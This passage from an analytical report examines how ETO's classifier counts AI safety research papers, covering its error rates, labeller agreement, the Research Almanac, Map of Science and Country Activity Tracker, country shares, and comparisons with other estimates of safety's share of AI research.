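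At least one rule applied to 99% of the development set, and each article received about five labels on average. The rules conflicted on 10.5% of articles. A model trained on the resulting labels has an advantage over the rules alone because it can learn other words that tend to appear in safety papers, and so recognise one that contains none of the chosen keywords. Ratner and colleagues found that, on four open-source datasets, models trained this way came within an average of 3.6% of the performance of models trained on large hand-labelled sets.

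The rules could still affect trends, because some used the publication year. If those rules made recent articles more likely to receive a safety label, part of any measured growth could come from the method. The vocabulary may also be out of date. ETO launched its safety data in 2023, and its change log lists no retraining of the safety classifier since. Silva and Oduro found that work on attacking, defending and constraining models rose from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025, so a model trained on older papers may miss some of the newer ones.

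### The classifier's scores

On the validation set, the classifier had a precision of 73.1%, a recall of 79.8% and an F1 of 76.3% for safety articles. ETO also reports a macro-averaged F1 of 82.5%, which is normally the unweighted average of the two classes' F1 scores. On that definition, F1 for the other articles would be 88.7% (2 × 82.5 − 76.3).

ETO doesn't publish the make-up of the validation set, but only one mix of articles fits all these scores. Per 1,000 articles, it works out as follows:

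| | Staff: safety | Staff: not safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier: safety | 247 | 91 | 338 |
| Classifier: not safety | 62 | 600 | 662 |
| Total | 309 | 691 | 1,000 |

About 31% of the validation articles were therefore safety articles, and the classifier wrongly flagged about 13% of the others (91 in every 691). The validation set was probably small. If ETO divided the labelled articles in the same proportions as the whole collection, the set contained about 420, around 130 of them on safety. Chance alone would then make the precision and recall estimates uncertain by about seven percentage points either way.

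### How consistent the labels were

These scores treat the staff labels as correct. To test that, other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of the articles, and the two sets of labels agreed 75% of the time. Raw agreement of this kind overstates consistency, because people who label at random will sometimes agree. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, explain the usual correction, Cohen's kappa:

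κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In one example, two obstetricians agreed on 85% of fetal heart recordings, but they would have agreed on 52% by chance, so kappa was 0.69. Silva and Oduro also found 85% agreement when two language models judged whether safety or ethics was a main goal of a paper, but kappa was only 0.46. The models judged that it was for most of the papers, so they would often have agreed by chance. Kappa can understate agreement in such cases, and an alternative measure gave 0.79.

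ETO doesn't report kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. If both sets of labels marked 31% of the 256 articles as safety, chance agreement would be 0.31² + 0.69², or about 57%, and kappa would be about 0.42. In that case, when one person labelled an article as safety, the other would have agreed only about 60% of the time.

The classifier matched the staff labels on about 85% of the validation articles, a higher rate than the second group of researchers reached on the articles they labeled. The two sets of articles may have differed in difficulty, but the classifier's rules may also reflect the habits of the staff whose labels guided them. High agreement with those labels doesn't establish that other experts would accept the classifier's decisions.

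### Why the scores do not carry over to the corpus

The 13% error rate can't hold across the corpus, where ETO flags only about 2% of AI articles as safety research. With a 13% error rate, the classifier would flag about 130 of every 1,000 AI articles even if none were about safety. It actually flags about 20, so it wrongly flags at most about 2% of AI articles.

The likely explanation is that ETO chose many of the articles it labelled because they might concern safety. That gave the validation set a far higher share of safety articles than the corpus has, and probably also a higher share of articles that resemble safety research but aren't.

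The published precision therefore can't simply be applied to the corpus. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.4% of non-safety articles, about 4 of every 20 flagged articles are mistakes and precision is 80%. If it wrongly flags 1%, half of them are mistakes. Recall could differ as well, and the same 20 flagged articles are compatible with quite different true numbers:

| Precision | Recall | True safety articles per 1,000 AI articles |
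|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 20 |
| 50% | 80% | 12.5 |
| 80% | 50% | 32 |

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* acknowledges that the model sometimes produces false positives and calls its figures estimates, but gives no error rate for the corpus.

To measure the real error, people would need to classify a random sample of articles with the AI label without seeing the model's answer. A simple sample of 1,000 would contain only about 20 articles flagged as safety research. Sampling flagged and unflagged articles separately and weighting the results by each group's share of the corpus would be more efficient, and Silva and Oduro checked their own labels this way. A sample of 500 flagged articles would measure precision to within about four percentage points. Measuring recall would require a larger sample of unflagged articles. At 80% precision, 2,000 unflagged articles would include about 8 missed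 safety articles if recall were 80%, and about 33 if recall were 50%.

Outside researchers could already do much of this testing, because the open dataset that Melot built has a safety label for each AI article in OpenAlex. But it has no safety label for articles that the AI classifier rejected, and some of those may be about safety. Governance and human-computer interaction are likely gaps, since neither is among the six arXiv subjects that CSET used to define AI. If the AI classifier finds 87% of safety articles, as it did for AI papers on arXiv, and the safety classifier finds 80% of those, together they find about 70%. A full test would also need a sample of articles without the AI label.

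## What the counts show and how they compare with others

ETO publishes figures based on its article labels through three free web tools. The tools all draw on the corpus but count different things, so their numbers aren't directly interchangeable.

### The three tools

The Research Almanac gives totals by subject and lists the leading countries, organisations and companies in each over a six-year period. It does this both for all English-language articles and for the 10% with the most citations in each publication year. Subjects overlap, so their totals can't be added together. ETO credits Melot with work on the Almanac's concept, design, engineering and maintenance. In 2026 ETO moved the data forward a year, to 2019–2024 (*Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*).

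The Map of Science displays nearly 92,000 research clusters. ETO forms them in four steps:

1. It links articles that cite one another or have similar titles and abstracts.
2. It sets aside articles with too few citation links to place reliably, and ignores links that make the groups change from one run to the next.
3. An algorithm sorts the remaining articles into groups with many links inside them and few between them. ETO breaks up any group of fewer than 50 articles and moves its members to the cluster they are most strongly connected to.
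4. It adds each article it had set aside to the closest cluster.

The Map shows each cluster as a dot. Related clusters sit close together, colours mark disciplines, and larger dots represent clusters with more articles from the past five years. Users can open a cluster to read a summary and see its key articles, authors and organisations. According to ETO, filtering for AI safety returns every cluster in which at least 10% of recent articles have that label. Most articles in such a cluster may be about something else, so adding up cluster sizes would greatly overstate the amount of AI safety research.

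The Map is better for finding topics. In *Red-hot topics in AI research*, ETO searched for clusters that were unusually large and fast-growing. Only 39 of about 86,000 qualified, and 21 of those were related to AI, including clusters on gender bias in language models, manipulation of facial recognition, and models that leak their training data.

Melot, Neha Singh and Brian Love developed the Map's original interface. ETO updates the information about each cluster roughly monthly, but it last rebuilt the clusters in December 2025. Before then, it grouped articles by citations alone. The new clusters do not match the old ones, as ETO notes in *Big changes to the Map of Science*, so nobody can follow a single cluster across the change.

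The Country Activity Tracker compares countries on AI research, patents and private investment. It counts all patents on the same invention as one and assigns them to the country where the first was filed. Its investment figures leave out publicly traded companies, which include the largest technology firms. ETO names Melot as the tracker's only engineer and one of several people behind its concept, design and maintenance. The last major data update was in October 2025. The charts site Our World in Data reuses the tracker's research counts in *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026), which covers 2016–2024.

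### Safety's share of AI research

ETO has published two analyses of AI safety research, one in April 2024 and an update in April 2025. The Almanac now has another year of data.

| | 2024 analysis | 2025 update | Almanac in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years covered | 2017–2022 | 2018–2023 | 2019–2024 |
| Safety articles | about 30,000 | about 45,000 | about 56,000 (calculated) |
| Share of AI research | 2% | about 2% | about 3% (calculated) |
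| With US authors | 40% | 30% | 21% |
| With Chinese authors | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Top-cited, with US authors | 58% | 44% | 30% |
| Top-cited, with Chinese authors | 20% | 18% | 16% |

The calculated figures come from the Almanac's country tables. ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors, or 21% of all safety articles, which implies a total of about 56,000. The same calculation for all AI research gives between 1.80 and 1.88 million articles, so safety makes up about 3% of AI research.

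Safety research grew by 315% between 2017 and 2022, which means that output in 2022 was 4.15 times output in 2017. Over five years, that is about 33% a year:

4.15^(1/5) − 1 ≈ 0.33

The update's figure of 312% growth for 2018–2023 also works out to 33% a year. ETO reported an especially big jump in 2023, but growth over the full five years was no faster than before.

Each of the three totals covers six years and shares five of them with the next, so the totals do not show yearly output. If a field grows steadily by 33% a year, its six-year total also rises by 33% each time the period moves forward a year. Starting from 30,000 articles, this growth would give totals of about 40,000 and then 53,000. The actual totals were somewhat higher, which could reflect the jump in 2023, revisions to the data, or both.

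A share calculated over six years can also hide a trend within them. AI research as a whole grew by 121% between 2017 and 2022, to a six-year total of about 1.2 million articles, according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*. Safety grew faster, so its share of each year's research must have risen:

share in 2022 / share in 2017 = 4.15 / 2.21 ≈ 1.9

Based on the rounded totals, safety's six-year share is 2.5% (30,000 of 1.2 million), a little above ETO's 2%. If both fields grew at steady rates, safety made up about 1.7% of AI research in 2017 and 3.2% in 2022. The exact levels are uncertain because the classifier's error rate across the corpus is unknown, but the share still rose if that rate stayed about the same.

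The newer data also show safety research growing faster than AI research. Between 2019 and 2024, it did so in all nine countries that are in the Almanac's top ten for both. In the United States, safety research grew by 66% and AI research by 35%, and in China they grew by 365% and 119%. Safety is still a small subject, though, and the Almanac has more than three times as many articles on AI in medicine, nearly 200,000.

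Safety articles are also cited more than AI articles generally, averaging 28 citations each in the 2025 update compared with 16. At 2% of AI articles, safety research would therefore receive about 3.5% of AI citations.

### The falling American share

The American share of safety articles fell from 40% to 30% between ETO's two analyses, and from 58% to 44% among top-cited articles. ETO wrote that American authors in the top-cited group had "dropped a couple percentage points" relative to European ones, and that the difference might not be meaningful. In the published figures, however, Europe's share rose from 15% to 17%, so the American lead shrank by 16 points, from 43 to 27. ETO may have been comparing the update with a recalculated version of the older data, but it does not say so.

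Revised data probably explain much of the fall in the American share. Between the two analyses, the total rose by about 15,000 articles, but the number with American authors rose only from about 12,000 to 13,500. Steady growth would put the 2017 total at about 2,200. If 40% of those were American, and ETO had changed nothing except to drop 2017 and add 2023, then 2023 would have had about 17,200 safety articles, only 14% of them American. It is hard to believe that the share fell that far in a single year.

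The number of American safety articles fell from about 13,500 in 2018–2023 to 11,829 in 2019–2024. American output was growing, so replacing 2018 with 2024 should have raised the count, and the drop is hard to explain without revisions to the data. In October 2025, between the two counts, ETO updated its source databases and replaced its model for identifying authors' organisations. ETO describes the new affiliation data as more accurate, so some of the earlier American articles may have been mislabelled.

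Missing data also lower every country's share, because ETO divides by all safety articles, including those with no known country. The ten leading countries have at most 31,796 safety articles between them, which leaves at least 24,000 not credited to any of them. Every other country has fewer articles than Japan's 931, so it would take at least 26 more countries to account for the rest. Many of these articles probably have no country recorded.

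Comparing countries avoids part of this problem. The United States had 3.3 times as many safety articles as China in the 2024 analysis, 2.5 times as many in the update, and 1.7 times as many in the latest data. China's much faster growth since 2019 suggests that some of this narrowing is real.

Safety research makes up 4.5% of American AI articles and 1.5% of Chinese ones in the latest data. These figures leave out work published only in Chinese, but that omission may matter less for safety than for AI in general. In their 2022 study of research clusters, CSET's Helen Toner and Ashwin Acharya informally checked three safety topics using Chinese keywords and found no additional clusters.

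### Other ways of counting

Toner and Acharya's main result was that safety might make up less than 1% of AI research, a lower share than ETO found. They looked for whole clusters of papers on robustness, interpretability and reward learning (training a system to work out what its objective should be, often from human behaviour or feedback). Their keyword search found 42 candidate clusters in which at least half the papers were about AI. They kept 13 after reading titles, then read a sample of abstracts and kept the eight in which at least 40% of papers seemed relevant.

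Those eight clusters held 15,197 papers, or 0.8% of the more than 1.9 million in all AI clusters. In their main results, Toner and Acharya estimated that between 62% and 96% of the papers in each cluster were about safety, which implies about 12,700 safety papers, or 0.7%. But they missed safety papers in clusters mainly about something else. They also left out bias and governance, and their clusters included papers from as early as 2000, when there was much less safety research.

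The 2026 study of three large machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, found a much steeper rise. It used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by title and abstract, and 2,328 (4.2%) were labelled as safety research. Its definition of safety was narrower than ETO's, with separate categories for fairness, truthfulness, and reliability and explanation.

| Year | Safety papers | Share | All accepted papers |
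|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

Most of the difference from ETO comes from the years covered. Three-quarters of the conference study's safety papers are from 2025 and 2026, which the Almanac does not yet include. For 2019–2024, the Almanac's period, the conference share is 1.9%, compared with about 3% in the Almanac. One would expect a lower share from the conference study's narrower definition, but the two studies also cover different research. ETO counts AI papers from all of science, while the conference study leaves out journals, workshops and preprints that no conference accepted.

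The definition may also have exaggerated the conference trend. It focuses on advanced AI models and misalignment, and few researchers were working on such models in 2019. A 2019 paper on fooling an image classifier might count as reliability research, while a similar 2026 paper on a chatbot might count as safety research. Some of the growth could therefore come from researchers applying old methods to new systems.

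Searching for the name of the field gives a far smaller number. *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety* (Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan, 2025) searched Scopus, a large index of research publications, for "AI safety" or "safe AI" in titles, abstracts and keywords, and analysed the 608 most-cited results from 1995 to June 2025. About 200 were from 2024, while ETO's figures imply thousands of safety articles a year. Papers on adversarial attacks or biased training data may not use either phrase, so the search can miss them. The study does not estimate safety's share of AI research, and its count is not a reliable total because it kept only the most-cited results.

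| Count | What counts as safety | Articles covered | Method | Share of AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO, 2025 update | Broad, including bias and explainability | English-language AI articles, 2018–2023 | Classifier | About 2% |
| Toner and Acharya | Robustness, interpretability, reward learning | AI research clusters, as of 2021 | Keywords, then reading samples | Under 1% |
| Conference study | Advanced models and misalignment | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Language model | 4.2% (0.3% in 2019, 8.3% in 2026) |
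| Azmi and colleagues | Use of two phrases | Scopus, 1995–June 2025 | Phrase search | Not estimated |

### From few papers to little effort

ETO shared its first analysis exclusively with Semafor, which reported in April 2024 that safety accounted for "only 2%" of AI research. The article suggested there was more talk about safety than hard data, and that the figure raised questions about public and private priorities. It also gave the opposite view, that 30,000 papers in a few years is a lot for such a young technology. Both views measure effort by the number of papers.

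Semafor also pointed out that CSET had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, a funder whose main backer strongly supports AI safety work. A low figure could help make the case for more funding. But ETO used a broad definition, and a narrower one would have produced an even lower figure.

Unpublished work is a more serious problem for the inference. Technology companies would argue that safety is built into their ordinary work, as Semafor noted, and many have published less since ChatGPT appeared. This affects safety's share only if companies withhold safety work and other AI work at different rates. Suppose that safety makes up 3% of published research. If researchers publish 40% of their safety work and 80% of everything else, the true share is:

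(3 / 0.4) / (3 / 0.4 + 97 / 0.8) ≈ 5.8%

If the two rates are reversed, the true share is about 1.5%. Companies might publish safety work more readily because it helps their reputation and reveals fewer commercial secrets, or less readily because it describes weaknesses in their products.

Companies' published AI research includes a larger share of safety work than AI research generally does. By ETO's broad definition, about 7% of AI articles from Microsoft and Meta and 9% of those from IBM are about safety, compared with about 3% worldwide. This could be because the companies do more safety research, or because they are more willing to publish it.

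Staff numbers measure effort more directly. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates from public information that safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at one large AI company, less than 1% at another, and a share in between at three more. These estimates don't suggest a large hidden safety workforce. However, they are shares of all employees, so safety's share of research staff could be higher, and they may miss people who work on safety in other teams. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts organisations and full-time staff across the field, but one reader replied that it had probably missed dozens of organisations.

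Paper counts and dedicated effort can also grow at different rates. The conference study checked safety papers for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It found links for five of the nine papers from 2019, but only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text was available. Much of the recent growth has therefore come from researchers with no identified link to specialist safety organisations.
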